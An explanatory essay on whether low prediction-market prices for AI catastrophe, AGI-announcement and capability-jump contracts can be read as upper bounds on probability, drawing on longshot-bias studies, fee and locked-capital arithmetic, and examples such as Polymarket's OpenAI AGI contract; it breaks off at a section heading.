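# Reading Low Prices on AI Catastrophe and Early-Breakthrough Markets as Upper Bounds

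## What a low price on an AI contract says, and the argument that it is a ceiling

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A YES contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A NO contract on the same event does the reverse. The price depends on what buyers offer and sellers accept, not on odds set by a bookmaker. Because the payout is one dollar, most people read a price in cents as a percentage chance. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) treated a 6-cent price as a 6% probability, and from that derived an "implied 94% chance" that the AI trade would hold through December.

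People who know something about betting often treat a low price as an upper limit on an event's probability rather than an estimate of it. Gamblers tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes, so cheap contracts return less per dollar than expensive ones, a pattern economists call the favorite-longshot bias. If cheap contracts are overpriced, a contract at 3 cents seems to show that the event has a chance of 3% or lower. This inference is the ceiling reading. Someone who accepts it can cite a catastrophe contract at 3 cents to dismiss anyone who puts the danger at 10%.

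Low prices on three kinds of AI contract are easily read as ceilings. Catastrophe contracts pay if AI causes enormous harm, such as the deaths of most people, by a stated date. AGI contracts pay if artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system as smart as a person, arrives by an early date, or if a company announces that it has. Capability-jump contracts pay if AI abilities improve sharply in a short time, for instance if a system solves a famous open problem. In April 2026, a capability-jump contract on whether OpenAI's next model would debut at a score of at least 1500 cost 22 cents, according to Struct, a site that logs trades on the exchange Polymarket.

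### How a contract trades

Polymarket and Kalshi are the two biggest real-money exchanges and together handle billions of dollars a month, but only a small share of that is on AI. A 2026 essay in Asterisk by a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus finds that sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, and counts only dozens of AI contracts, with about $25 million traded on them.

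One of the AI contracts is Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, which opened on October 28, 2025. It resolves to YES if OpenAI or its official representative announces by December 31, 2026 that the company has created an AGI, and otherwise to NO. Resolution is the official decision, after which the winning side gets its dollar. The primary source for that decision is official information from OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts.

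The dollar that a winning contract pays comes from the traders themselves. In May 2026 Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a log of the contract's trades, showed one account buying 1,028 NO contracts at 88 cents each while another bought 1,028 YES contracts at 12 cents each. Before fees, the two put in about $905 and $123, and whoever is right collects the full $1,028. Buying NO at 88 cents is therefore the same bet as selling YES at 12 cents.

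Suppose a trader thinks the announcement has a 20% chance. She values a YES contract at 20 cents, so at 13 cents she expects to gain 7 cents on each one, and she buys. Another trader puts the chance at 5%. He values a NO contract at 95 cents, pays 88, and also expects to gain 7 cents. Her purchases push the YES price up and his push it down, until nobody with money to spare expects enough profit from buying either contract. This is the basic case for reading a price as a probability. It assumes that traders care only about expected profit and have plenty of money to leave on the exchange until December.

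A contract rarely has a single price. In May the best offer to buy YES (the bid) was 12 cents and the best offer to sell it (the ask) was 13. The usual convention, according to Asterisk's essay, is to quote the midpoint. This hardly matters when the gap is one cent, but it can matter a lot when prices are near zero. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* listed a contract on a valuation below $1.25 trillion at 2.4 cents for YES and 99.4 cents for NO. A NO price of 99.4 implies a YES bid of 0.6, and the page displayed the midpoint, 1.5%. The 2.4 is the better ceiling, because YES was on offer at that price and not at 1.5 cents. Anyone who thought the chance was well above 2.4% could have bought at 2.4 cents and expected a profit, and nobody did.

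Kalshi and Polymarket decide what happened in different ways. Kalshi leaves it to a staff member with good judgment, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Polymarket relies on a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who stake their coins. Voters on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners.

Manifold, by contrast, runs on play money, and its users write the questions. On its version of the OpenAI question for the previous year, *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, a single bet of 500 play-money units moved the price from 23% to 15%. The site offered newcomers 1,000 units to start with. Manifold users don't give up interest on real savings by holding a contract for years, so explanations of overpricing that rest on idle capital fit Kalshi and Polymarket better.

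### The money behind 13 cents

By June 2026 the OpenAI contract had attracted 504 traders and $78,000 in total volume, according to Struct, with about $9,100 of liquidity, or money available to trade. The log's 25 latest entries covered six days and totaled less than $280. Two accounts made 14 of them. One of the two had bought hundreds of YES shares at 12 cents in May and was now selling YES shares at 13 cents in lots worth a few dollars.

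None of this is unusual. Asterisk's essay puts the median volume of contracts on risks such as wars and bank failures at $82,000. It also finds that among contracts lasting 90 days or more, a group that includes this one, the more heavily traded were more accurate. It calls the AI contracts on offer too low in quality to help anyone make a decision, but its example is Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI model, which rely on a voting site to pick the winner. Unlike those, the OpenAI contract at least runs long enough to be of interest.

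The price of Polymarket's contract moved little in its first eight months. In late 2025 The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year. The Polymarket contract cost 16 cents in April 2026 and mostly between 11 and 15 cents in May and June. In April, Kalshi's contracts cost 15 cents for an announcement before 2027, 26 cents for one before 2028 and 44 cents for one before 2030, according to *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing by the crypto wallet company Solflare. Polymarket's 2025 edition had drawn more money, $358,000 in all. Its last trades were at a tenth of a cent, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*.

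On September 3, 2026, the event happened or nearly happened, depending on how one reads the rules. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he closed the briefing with the words quoted in its title. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) left the hedge out of its headline. A YES holder can point to a statement by an official representative and to credible reporting, while a NO holder can point to the word "personally" and the "spiritual concept" remark. The spring price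 of 12 or 13 cents had to include the chance of an ambiguous outcome like this one, including the chance that an executive would make an enthusiastic claim at a product launch.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the ceiling reading runs as follows.

1. Cheap contracts cost too much on average: fewer of them pay than their prices imply.
2. The causes of this overpricing act on AI contracts too. Fees and locked-up money create a floor, below which it does not pay to push a price down, and enthusiasts pay extra to own a YES on a thrilling event.
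3. No opposing force pushes the price of an AI contract below the probability.
4. The contract event, meaning what the rules say must happen, is the target event, meaning what the reader wants to know about.
5. Corrections measured on resolved markets apply to AI contracts.

Therefore the probability of the target event is no higher than the price.

Premise 1 is not enough on its own, because it describes an average over thousands of contracts, and some of them could still be far too cheap. Asterisk's essay mentions a Kalshi contract on whether German COVID cases would top 35,000 in the last week of December 2021. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron wave hit, and it resolved YES. One such case is consistent with premise 1, since a few in every hundred contracts priced at 3 cents should pay out. But the reader of a single AI contract needs some reason to think it is one of the overpriced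 ones, and premises 2 and 3 are supposed to supply it.

Premise 2 is weak for the OpenAI contract, because the floor explains very little of a 13-cent price. A skeptic who bought NO at 88 cents in June stood to gain 12 cents by the end of December. That is a return of nearly 14% in under seven months, which is ample reason to bet against a price one thinks is too high. On a 3-cent contract with five years to run, the skeptic would pay 97 cents to gain 3, a return of about 3% over the whole five years, and may well leave it alone. The floor therefore raises prices most for the cheapest and most distant contracts, and that is where it most supports reading the price as a ceiling. The OpenAI contract also isn't a longshot if the word covers only prices below ten cents, so the record of the cheapest contracts applies to it less directly.

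Premise 3 looks weakest for the cheapest and most distant AI contracts. Few people want to own a claim that pays a dollar only after most of humanity has died, and their reluctance holds the price down. Suppose the true probability of a catastrophe is 5%. Fees and enthusiasts add 2 cents to the price, but reluctance to hold the contract subtracts 4, so it trades at 3 cents. Every cause that premise 2 lists is at work, yet the price is below the true probability. We can't learn the net effect for catastrophe contracts from the record of ordinary cheap contracts on sport or politics, because a dollar won on a football match is worth the same as any other dollar.

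Premise 4 fails for the OpenAI contract on most readings of what people want to learn from it. OpenAI could announce AGI without having built it, or build AGI and call it something else. Another company could build AGI first, and the contract would then pay nothing. Users of the Manifold question had already noticed the difference between announcing AGI and building it. One thought a declaration unlikely because OpenAI reportedly needed $100 billion in profits before it could make one, and another replied that the company only had to claim it. The contract's price is therefore not a ceiling on the probability that anyone will build AGI by the end of 2026.

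Premise 5 has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the correction has the same direction for AI contracts as for resolved ones, so AI contracts also pay out less often than their prices imply. This is enough to treat the price as a ceiling. Converting a price of 3 cents into a probability of, say, 2% requires the strong reading, on which the correction also has the same size. Both readings are open to doubt because researchers can measure a correction only on contracts that have resolved, and the AI contracts that people care about most resolve late or never.

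### Three things a price might bound

Suppose all five premises hold. The conclusion is still ambiguous, because "the probability" could mean several things.

It could mean a frequency. If 3 in every 100 contracts that traded at 4 cents paid out, then 4 cents was a ceiling on how often similar contracts pay. Premise 1 is a claim of this sort, and anyone with the records can test it. Asterisk's essay tests prices this way, comparing those from 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the outcomes.

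The price could reflect the crowd's average belief. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* takes this view, describing prices as "reflecting the market's collective belief". But a trader who stakes $1,000 can count for as much as a hundred who stake $10 each, and people who never trade don't count at all. Confirming that a price is a ceiling on the crowd's average belief would require surveying the crowd, because outcomes don't show what people believed.

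The price could also mean the probability that a well-informed person should hold. Alexander reads prices this way. He writes that traders of a $6 million Polymarket contract on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power had probably converged on "the most accurate probability possible with existing knowledge". People who cite a low price to settle an argument about AI also need it to have this meaning, which is the hardest to establish.

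An episode from Alexander's post shows why. Twelve hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize announcement, a Polymarket contract on the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado stood at 4%. Someone then bought enough to move it to 73%, and Machado won. The buyer had apparently found a draft of the announcement in a nonpublic part of the Nobel website. Her win is compatible with 4-cent contracts being overpriced as a class, and 4% may have been a sensible estimate for most observers, but it was not a ceiling for the buyer. How often a class of contracts pays out limits what a person should believe about one of them only if that person knows nothing that sets it apart from the rest.

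AI contracts have insiders too, since staff at a laboratory know what its next model can do and may know what its president plans to tell the press. An outsider who follows the research closely could also know more than the average trader. If the price is too low, these people can profit by buying, which would correct it, but they have a strong reason to do so only where a lot of money is at stake. In the OpenAI contract, $1,000 spent at 13 cents buys about 7,700 contracts. Someone who believes in a 20% chance expects to make about $540 on them after waiting until the end of the year, and a much larger order would push up the price she pays. Few AI researchers will go to the trouble for that profit, so their failure to bid the contract up to 20 cents is weak evidence that they think the chance is lower.

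## How often cheap contracts pay: the record of the longshot bias

The first premise of reading low prices as upper bounds is that cheap contracts pay less often than their prices imply. Economists have tested this on the two big exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. It clearly holds on Kalshi, but on Polymarket whether it holds depends on how the results are averaged. The shortfall looks much larger as a loss per dollar than as a correction to a probability, so the two measures need to be kept separate.

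### Return and probability error

Suppose buyers pay 5 cents each for 100 YES contracts, and 3 of them pay out $1 each. The buyers spend $5 and collect $3, so their return (the gain or loss per dollar paid) is −40%. The probability error, which is the share of contracts that pay out minus the average price, is 3% minus 5%, or −2 percentage points. Buyers on the other side pay 95 cents each for 100 NO contracts and collect on 97 of them. They gain the $2 that the YES buyers lose, but they spend $95, so their return is only 2.1%.

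Someone deciding whether to buy a contract needs to know the return, but someone turning its price into a probability needs the probability error. A 40% average loss on 5-cent contracts means that they pay out 3% of the time instead of 5%, which is a small error in probability despite the large loss. The same error causes a larger percentage loss at lower prices: half a point is a 10% loss at 5 cents and a 50% loss at 1 cent.

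### Kalshi

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) used Kalshi's trading records from the exchange's opening in 2021 through April 2025. They kept the 46,282 contracts that were open for at least 24 hours and drew at least $1,000. For each one, they recorded the last price before closing and any available prices at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. Counting the YES and NO sides of each trade separately gave them 313,972 prices.

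Contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% on average, after fees. Contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Across all prices, the average return before fees was −20%. This average can be negative even though traders only pass money to one another before fees, because it gives every price the same weight, however little money it represents. In the example above, the returns of −40% and +2.1% average about −19%, although the dollar gains and losses cancel out. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, make this point about the Kalshi figures and measure profits in cents per contract instead.

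Kalshi's data also record which trader posted the offer (the maker) and which accepted it (the taker). Takers' returns averaged −31.46%, against −9.64% for makers. Takers pay the ask, and in this period only they paid fees. A maker who buys YES pays the bid, which is lower. Makers still lost money on average on contracts at 10 cents or less, so even the bid was too high for these contracts, and the spread and fees don't fully explain the overpricing.

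To measure mispricing, Bürgi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the profit on YES contracts. The line predicts a loss of 1.736 cents, minus 0.034 cents for every cent of price. A 5-cent contract would therefore lose about 1.6 cents on average, which means it would pay out about 3.4% of the time. The line is a poor guide to the cheapest contracts because it implies that those priced below about 1.7 cents have a negative probability of paying out.

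A direct count gives a smaller error. Becker (2026), in *The Microstructure of Wealth Transfer in Prediction Markets*, found that Kalshi contracts priced at 5 cents paid out 4.18% of the time, 0.82 percentage points below the rate implied by the price, for a return of about −16%.

Low-priced YES contracts, the kind that people cite about AI, were about as overpriced in early 2025 as in 2024. The slope of the fitted line fell from 0.048 to 0.021, which Bürgi and colleagues read as some evidence of a weaker bias, but almost all of the change was in high-priced contracts. The two lines imply that the profit on a 95-cent YES contract fell from 2.8 cents to 0.1, while the loss on a 5-cent YES contract went from about 1.6 cents to 1.7.

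Bürgi and colleagues also modeled what could cause these losses. If traders disagree but are right on average, makers should profit from takers with extreme opinions, and profit most on cheap contracts. The data show the reverse. The model fits only if traders' average belief is also closer to 50% than the true probability is, by 6% to 12% of the distance. With a 9% shift, traders would on average give a 6.3% chance to an event with a true chance of 2%. So a fairly mild misjudgment can cause very large percentage losses.

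Betting against the bias pays poorly. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 33%, and the markets were too small to interest most professionals. Bürgi and colleagues add that traders may not have known about the bias, in which case publishing the finding could shrink it.

### Polymarket: the same trades, three answers

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied about 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. They define a longshot as any purchase below 10 cents, whether of YES or NO, and calculate what it would have earned if held to resolution. Longshots were 18% of purchases in resolved markets but 1.2% of the money spent, or $273.6 million.

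Their result depends on what counts as one observation. Polymarket groups related contracts under one heading. For example, "Presidential Election Winner 2024" had a separate contract for each candidate. An average can weight each contract, each dollar, or each heading equally.

| What counts equally | Longshot return | 95% interval | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.30% | −8.38% to −4.22% | +0.24 points |
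| Each dollar (for the error, each share bought) | −19.35% | −46.99% to +8.30% | −0.23 points |
| Each heading | +4.09% | +1.29% to +6.90% | +0.20 points |

An invented example shows how grouping contracts can reverse the sign of the average return. One heading has a single contract, on which longshot buyers gained 30%. Another has nine contracts, on which they lost 20% on average. The average over the ten contracts is −15%, but the average over the two headings is +5%, because the second heading has nine times the weight of the first in the contract average and the same weight in the heading average.

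The Polymarket data show the same pattern. Giving each heading equal weight raises the longshot return by 10.3 points, and almost none of the change comes from how contracts are combined within a heading. Headings with 26 or more contracts make up under 1% of headings but hold 15% of the contracts, and those contracts lost 34% on average. Returns don't change steadily with heading size, since contracts under headings with two to five contracts gained almost 40%.

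The loss per dollar is large because longshot buyers put most of their money into headings with poor returns. Leaving out the ten largest headings shrinks the loss from 19.35% to 10.6%. The interval is wide enough to include zero because the result depends so heavily on a few headings.

For someone looking at one AI contract, the average that counts every contract equally is more suitable than the dollar-weighted one, which mainly describes the bets that attracted the most money. Most AI contracts attract little. But the equal-contract average is heavily influenced by long lists of related outcomes. For contracts that stand alone under their heading, the longshot loss was only 2.34%. That figure is also imperfect, because more than half of those contracts must be about cryptocurrency prices, since the other categories have too few headings to account for them.

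### Cheap contracts that paid more often than their prices

In the first row of the table, buyers lost 6.3% on the average contract, even though the contracts paid 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. Both can be true because the two measures are averaged differently.

If one of 200 contracts priced at 1 cent pays, the payout rate is 0.5%, so the error is −0.5 points and the return is −50%. If 18 of 200 contracts priced at 8 cents pay, the payout rate is 9%, so the error is +1 point and the return is +12.5%. Over all 400 contracts, the average error is +0.25 points but the average return is −18.75%. A person who put one dollar into each contract would lose almost a fifth of the money, while a person who bought one share of each would spend $18 and collect $19.

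Reading a low price as a ceiling is a claim about probability, so the relevant test is the pricing error. Polymarket's longshots were slightly too cheap when each contract counts equally, but slightly too expensive when each share does. With shares weighted equally, the win rate minus the price was −0.23 percentage points, with an interval of −0.55 to +0.09. That small error produced a 19% loss because the average longshot share cost 1.17 cents.

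In the equal-contract data, every price band from 4 cents up to 50 cents paid less often than its price implied, but below 4 cents the direction of the error varied. No band under 10 cents was off by more than 0.53 points, while the band starting at 35 cents was off by 5.86. Contracts under 5 cents also lost less on average (0.53%, which is indistinguishable from zero) than contracts under 20 cents (14.93%).

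The case for reading a price as an upper bound is therefore stronger for a contract at 13 cents, like the one on OpenAI announcing AGI, than for one at 2 or 3 cents. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a very low price on a catastrophe that way. The loss per dollar on contracts under 5 cents was still 17.94%, but that figure also depends on a few popular headings.

Other checks gave mixed results. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept only markets scheduled to close at least 90 days before the end of their data, the equal-contract return rose to +30.66%, so the negative sign in the full sample depends on recent markets. Longshot buyers who accepted a seller's price lost 31.17% on the average contract, while those who posted an offer and waited lost 3.50%. Takers also did worse than makers on Kalshi. The losses also appeared in markets without reported fees, and accounts that habitually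 bought longshots did about as badly per dollar as other accounts.

### Technology, sports and single companies

In *Polymarket Users*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to sort contracts into seven categories. None of them is AI, and the closest match is Tech. The returns below are for longshots, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Category | Each contract equal | Each dollar equal |
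|---|---|---|
| Tech | −20.68% (−35.74 to −5.63) | −18.91% (−42.29 to +4.46) |
| Politics | −16.34% (−23.30 to −9.39) | −46.15% (−68.34 to −23.96) |
| Crypto | −14.84% (−17.81 to −11.87) | −12.63% (−19.84 to −5.41) |
| Culture | −26.49% (−35.84 to −17.14) | −18.78% (−43.32 to +5.76) |
| Finance | −2.62% (−11.45 to +6.22) | −72.40% (−93.32 to −51.48) |
| Weather | −25.15% (−32.30 to −18.00) | +24.74% (+2.49 to +47.00) |
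| Sports | +2.43% (−0.93 to +5.79) | +18.11% (−74.68 to +110.91) |

Buyers of Tech longshots lost about a fifth of their money by either method, which gives some support to reading low prices as upper bounds. But the per-dollar interval includes zero, and the per-contract interval allows anything from a mild bias to a severe one. The intervals are wide because Tech has only 3,647 contracts with longshot purchases, 0.6% of the total.

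A 5-cent Tech contract with the average return would pay out about 4.0% of the time, or 3.2% to 4.7% across the interval. This conversion is rough because the average covers every price below 10 cents and the return varies with price.

Sports is the clear exception, with longshots doing slightly better than break even per contract, though the interval includes zero. Because sports supplies just over half of all contracts with longshot purchases, it masks the results in the other six categories, which together lost about 16% per contract. The exception isn't unique to Polymarket. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites earlier findings of a reversed bias, with longshots underpriced, in American baseball and hockey betting.

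In weather markets, the direction of the longshot bias depends on the weighting used. In *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) studied contracts on daily maximum temperatures and found longshots overpriced mainly when the outcome was still some way off. Correcting the prices with a fitted curve did not improve the forecasts by a statistically significant amount.

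AI contracts differ from the average in form as well as subject, since most of the ones people quote are YES contracts about a named company. Bartlett and O'Hara compared Kalshi contracts about a single company or person with contracts on broad measures such as inflation or a stock index. Across 6,386 single-name contracts, the average YES price was 4.5 points higher than the percentage that paid. For the broad group, the gap was 0.2 points. Single-name YES contracts were too expensive in every price band, and the gap was widest for those priced in the forties, of which only 37% paid.

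This is better evidence for premise 1, as applied to a contract about OpenAI, than the Polymarket averages, which mix cheap YES and cheap NO contracts. Becker also found that YES does worse than NO across the price range. But the 4.5 points can't apply to a cheap contract, since that would cut a 5-cent price to half a percent. And only 41 of the 15,516 contracts in the single-name group concern OpenAI's governance, while 5,642 concern Spotify rankings.

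### How far to lower a 5-cent price

Becker's count lowers a 5-cent price to a probability of 4.18%. The Polymarket curve lowers it by at most about half a percentage point. The Tech average would lower it by about one point, and the straight line fitted to Kalshi prices by 1.6 points, but neither is based on a count of contracts at 5 cents. The best-supported correction is therefore less than one point.

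The longshot bias does little to settle an argument about AI. Someone who puts the chance of an event at 10% when the contract costs 5 cents already disagrees with the market by 5 points, and the bias widens that gap by less than one point. If the low price is a good reason to doubt the 10% estimate, that is mostly because the market is trustworthy, with the bias adding little.

The correction is also too small to check on AI contracts. Distinguishing a true payout rate of 4.18% from 5% takes roughly 2,800 independent contracts at that price, by the usual two-standard-error rule. The Asterisk essay reports only dozens of AI contracts on Kalshi, at all prices.

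Contracts at the same price can have very different chances of paying out, even when their average is measured perfectly. If nine in ten contracts at 5 cents had a true chance of 2% and the tenth had a chance of 23.8%, the group would pay out 4.18% of the time, the rate Becker found. A buyer who could spot the tenth kind would be paying 5 cents for a contract worth almost 24 cents.

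## Fees, locked capital and the lowest price a contract can reach

The largest correction to a 5-cent price is 1.6 points, and it comes from Kalshi prices in the last ten days of trading. Many AI contracts have months or years to run, and anyone who bets against one has to leave money on the exchange that long. If one person spends $1,000 on YES contracts at 3 cents, NO buyers have to put up about $32,300 to match her, and they gain $1,000 if the event doesn't happen. The second premise of the ceiling reading, that a floor holds low prices up, depends partly on the cost of tying up this money.

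### The no-trade range

Let q be the probability of the event, p the price of a YES contract in dollars, T the number of years to resolution, and r the yearly return traders could earn elsewhere. Suppose for now that there are no fees, everyone agrees on q, and traders care only about expected profit.

A trader who spends p on a YES contract expects to collect q. If she invested p elsewhere, she would end up with p(1+r)^T. She therefore buys only if q is larger, which means p must be below q/(1+r)^T.

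A trader who buys NO spends 1 − p and expects to collect 1 − q. Invested elsewhere, the same money would grow to (1−p)(1+r)^T, so he buys only if 1 − q is larger. He therefore stays out when the price p is below 1 − (1−q)/(1+r)^T.

Neither side has a reason to trade between these two prices. The width of this no-trade range is 1 − 1/(1+r)^T, whatever the probability of the event. If the event has a 3% chance, the contract resolves in five years and r is 4%, the range is 2.5 to 20.3 cents.

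For an impossible event, the bottom of the range is zero. With r at 4%, the top is 3.8 cents for a contract with one year to run, 11 cents for three years and 32 cents for ten. Pushing the price below the top doesn't pay, so defenders of the ceiling reading treat the top as a floor, but nothing raises a lower price to that level. The ten-year contract would cost 32 cents only if some people were willing to pay that much for it, and it would cost nothing if nobody wanted YES.

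The floor also falls as the contract's end date approaches. For an impossible event, it is 3.8 cents a year before that date, 1.9 cents six months before and 0.3 cents in the last month. If a contract on an AI catastrophe drops from 4 cents in January to 2 cents in July, traders may not have changed their minds about the risk.

### From a price back to a probability

An observer sees the price and wants the probability, so the range has to be rewritten as bounds on q. If YES buyers are not pushing the price up, q is at most p(1+r)^T. If NO buyers are not pushing it down, q is at least 1 − (1−p)(1+r)^T, or zero if that is negative.

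In June 2026, the Polymarket contract on OpenAI announcing AGI cost 13 cents and had about seven months to run. If r is 4%, that price is consistent with any probability from 11.0% to 13.3%. At the same rate, a 3-cent contract with five years to run is consistent with any probability from zero to 3.65%.

Locked capital alone therefore puts the upper bound slightly above the price, and the gap grows with the time to resolution. At a price of 3 cents, the upper bound on the probability is 3.1% for a contract that resolves in one year and 4.4% for one that resolves in ten.

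Locked capital can leave a price above or below the probability, depending on whether it deters NO buyers or YES buyers. Suppose the 3-cent contract has five years to run. If the event is impossible, a NO buyer earns only about 0.6% a year and can do better elsewhere, so the price stays above the probability. If the true chance is 3.6%, a YES buyer expects to turn 3 cents into 3.6, which is 3.7% a year. She can also do better elsewhere, so the price stays below the probability. An observer can't tell these cases apart from the price alone, so locked capital supports reading the price as an upper bound only if something else is holding the price up, such as buyers who want YES for reasons other than profit.

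### Fees and price steps

Kalshi's fee for accepting an offer is 0.07 × p × (1−p) per contract, where p is the price in dollars, and the exchange rounds the total up to the next cent. Kalshi filed that formula with its US regulator in 2022, and 0xinsider, an analytics site, gives examples that match the exchange's February 2026 schedule. At a YES price of 3 cents, the fee before rounding is 0.2 cents for either side, so a YES buyer can expect a profit only if the probability is above 3.2%, and a NO buyer only if it is below 2.8%.

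A fee of this shape can't keep a price above zero by itself, because it shrinks as the price falls and never takes more than 7% of what a NO buyer gains when the event doesn't happen. Combined with locked capital, it raises the floor slightly. For an impossible event one year away, with r at 4%, the floor rises from 3.8 cents to 4.1.

Polymarket uses the same formula with rates that vary by subject. Since November 20, 2026, the rate has been 0.05 for technology, up from 0.04, while culture contracts have a rate of 0.01 and geopolitical contracts have no fee. Only takers pay, so a skeptic who posts an offer and waits for someone to accept it pays no fee. Kalshi charges makers in some markets, at about a quarter of the taker rate. In a test order of 50,000 contracts by the trading firm River Markets, fees on Kalshi were $598 for accepting offers and $155 for posting them.

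For very small orders, rounding matters more than the fee rate. A person who buys a single NO contract on Kalshi at 99 cents pays a 1-cent fee and can't make any money. Someone who buys 100 of them pays 7 cents in fees and gains 93 cents after the fee if the event doesn't happen.

Exchanges also limit prices to fixed steps. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) covers Kalshi trades through 2025, when prices ran from 1 to 99 cents. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance could not trade below 1 cent, ten times its probability. Le left out prices below 5 cents, partly because a one-step change there is so large relative to the price. Rounding to whole cents can move a price by half a cent, which is large compared with the 0.82-point error found in the best count of Kalshi's 5-cent contracts. Polymarket allows finer steps. The 2025 edition of its OpenAI contract traded at a tenth of a cent,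 and in July 2026 Polymarket cut the step on its World Cup match contracts to a quarter of a cent.

### Interest on positions

An exchange can lower the floor by paying interest on the money it holds. If it pays a yearly rate i on open positions, a trader gives up only the difference between r and i, and (1+r)/(1+i) replaces 1+r in the formulas.

Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and on open positions, which it values at the last traded price. The rate was 4.05% when the program began, and Kalshi can change it at any time. Only eligible users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250 receive interest. When the YES price is low, interest helps NO buyers much more than YES buyers, because NO buyers have more money in the contract. A NO contract at 97 cents earns about 3.4 cents a year, and a YES contract at 3 cents earns about a tenth of a cent.

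The table compares a trader who earns no interest with one who earns Kalshi's 3.5%, when both could earn 4% elsewhere.

| Years to resolution | Floor for an impossible event, no interest | Same, with 3.5% interest | Highest probability a 3-cent price allows, no interest | Same, with 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 cents | 0.5 cents | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 11.1 cents | 1.4 cents | 3.4% | 3.0% |
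| 10 | 32.4 cents | 4.7 cents | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Interest helps by lowering the upper bound to almost exactly the price. It also removes most of the reason to think the price is too high, so an observer has less to subtract from it. The price floor could even be zero for some traders. In February 2026 Robinhood's *High-Yield Cash Program interest rate (APY)* listed 3.35% for idle cash in the broker's premium accounts, and a person choosing between that and a NO contract on Kalshi would lose nothing by waiting for the contract to resolve.

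Kalshi's contract on OpenAI achieving AGI before 2030 cost 44 cents in April 2026, with about 3.7 years to run. That price is compatible with any probability from 35% to 51% for traders who earn no interest, but only 43% to 45% for those who earn 3.5%.

Traders on Polymarket still forgo returns on money locked in AI contracts. The exchange has paid a 4.00% holding reward to "keep long-term pricing accurate", but only on selected events. In March 2026 it listed thirteen, covering American elections, national leaders leaving office and a ceasefire in Ukraine, but none about AI. Anyone who bet against the OpenAI contract gave up the whole return available elsewhere.

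### What near-impossible events cost

The formulas depend on r, which no one outside the market can observe directly. One way to measure r is from the price of a contract on an event that almost nobody expects, because that price must come from something other than probability. The best-known example is Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025.

Neyman (2025), in the LessWrong essay *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, reports that three days after that contract opened, traders had bet over $100,000 and the price had reached 5 cents before settling at 3. Anyone could have won more than $13,000 by taking the other side of the open YES bids, but this required locking up over $1 million until the end of the year for a return of about 1%.

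Locked capital fits the 3-cent price very well. The contract had about nine months to run, and with r at 4%, the lowest price for a contract on an impossible event over that period is 2.9 cents. One commenter on the essay noted that a one-year Treasury bill paid about 4.0% at the time, while a NO contract at 97.3 cents yielded 3.6% a year.

The price didn't stay near the floor. A 2026 Gizmodo article on the bets reports that YES was hovering around 3% at the end of 2025, by which time traders had put $3.3 million into the contract. With a month to go, the floor should have been about 0.3 cents. Someone who bought NO at 97 cents in December would have earned 3% in a month, or 44% a year. Either very few people with spare money were paying attention, or Polymarket traders wanted much more than 4% a year for tying up their money.

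Neyman's explanation is closer to the latter possibility. He suggests that some people pay 3 cents for YES because they expect to sell it later at a profit to NO holders who want their cash back. In an example from the comments, a trader buys NO at 97 cents in the spring. In November he sees a candidate for mayor of New York trading at 70 cents and thinks the candidate has an 85% chance of winning. He sells his NO for 95 cents and spends the money on the candidate, which gives him an expected payout of about $1.15 instead of a certain $1. The YES holder, who paid 3 cents, sells at 5 cents.

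Neyman gives the 2024 election as an example. Contracts on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky cost about 0.3 cents in late October and about 1.5 cents on election day. Her chances hadn't improved, but NO holders urgently needed money for other bets. That June, Polymarket had priced a Democratic win in Kentucky at 6.5%, while Neyman thought the real chance was about 1%, so traders who kept their cash instead of buying NO were passing up a fairly safe return of 16% a year.

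If r can be 16%, the floor for an impossible event one year away is almost 14 cents, far higher than the usual calculation suggests. But a high r also weakens the upper bound, because it discourages YES buyers too. A 3-cent contract with five years to run would then be consistent with a probability of up to 6.3%. People who attribute low AI prices to traders' scarce cash should accept both effects.

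Neyman considers other reasons to buy YES on a near-impossible event, including sincere belief, jokes and the chance that Polymarket resolves the contract wrongly, but doubts that any of them accounts for a price of 3 cents. Several commenters thought he dismissed wrong resolutions too quickly. Another reported that a well-known trader, who said he knew the biggest YES holders, had confirmed that the cash explanation was part of the reason and that the rest involved payments to people who post offers. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* describes a program that pays traders for leaving balanced offers close to the middle price. According to a commenter, when that price is under 10 cents, traders must post offers to both buy and sell to qualify. A trader can therefore earn money by bidding for YES on an event she considers impossible.

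### Using such a contract as a control

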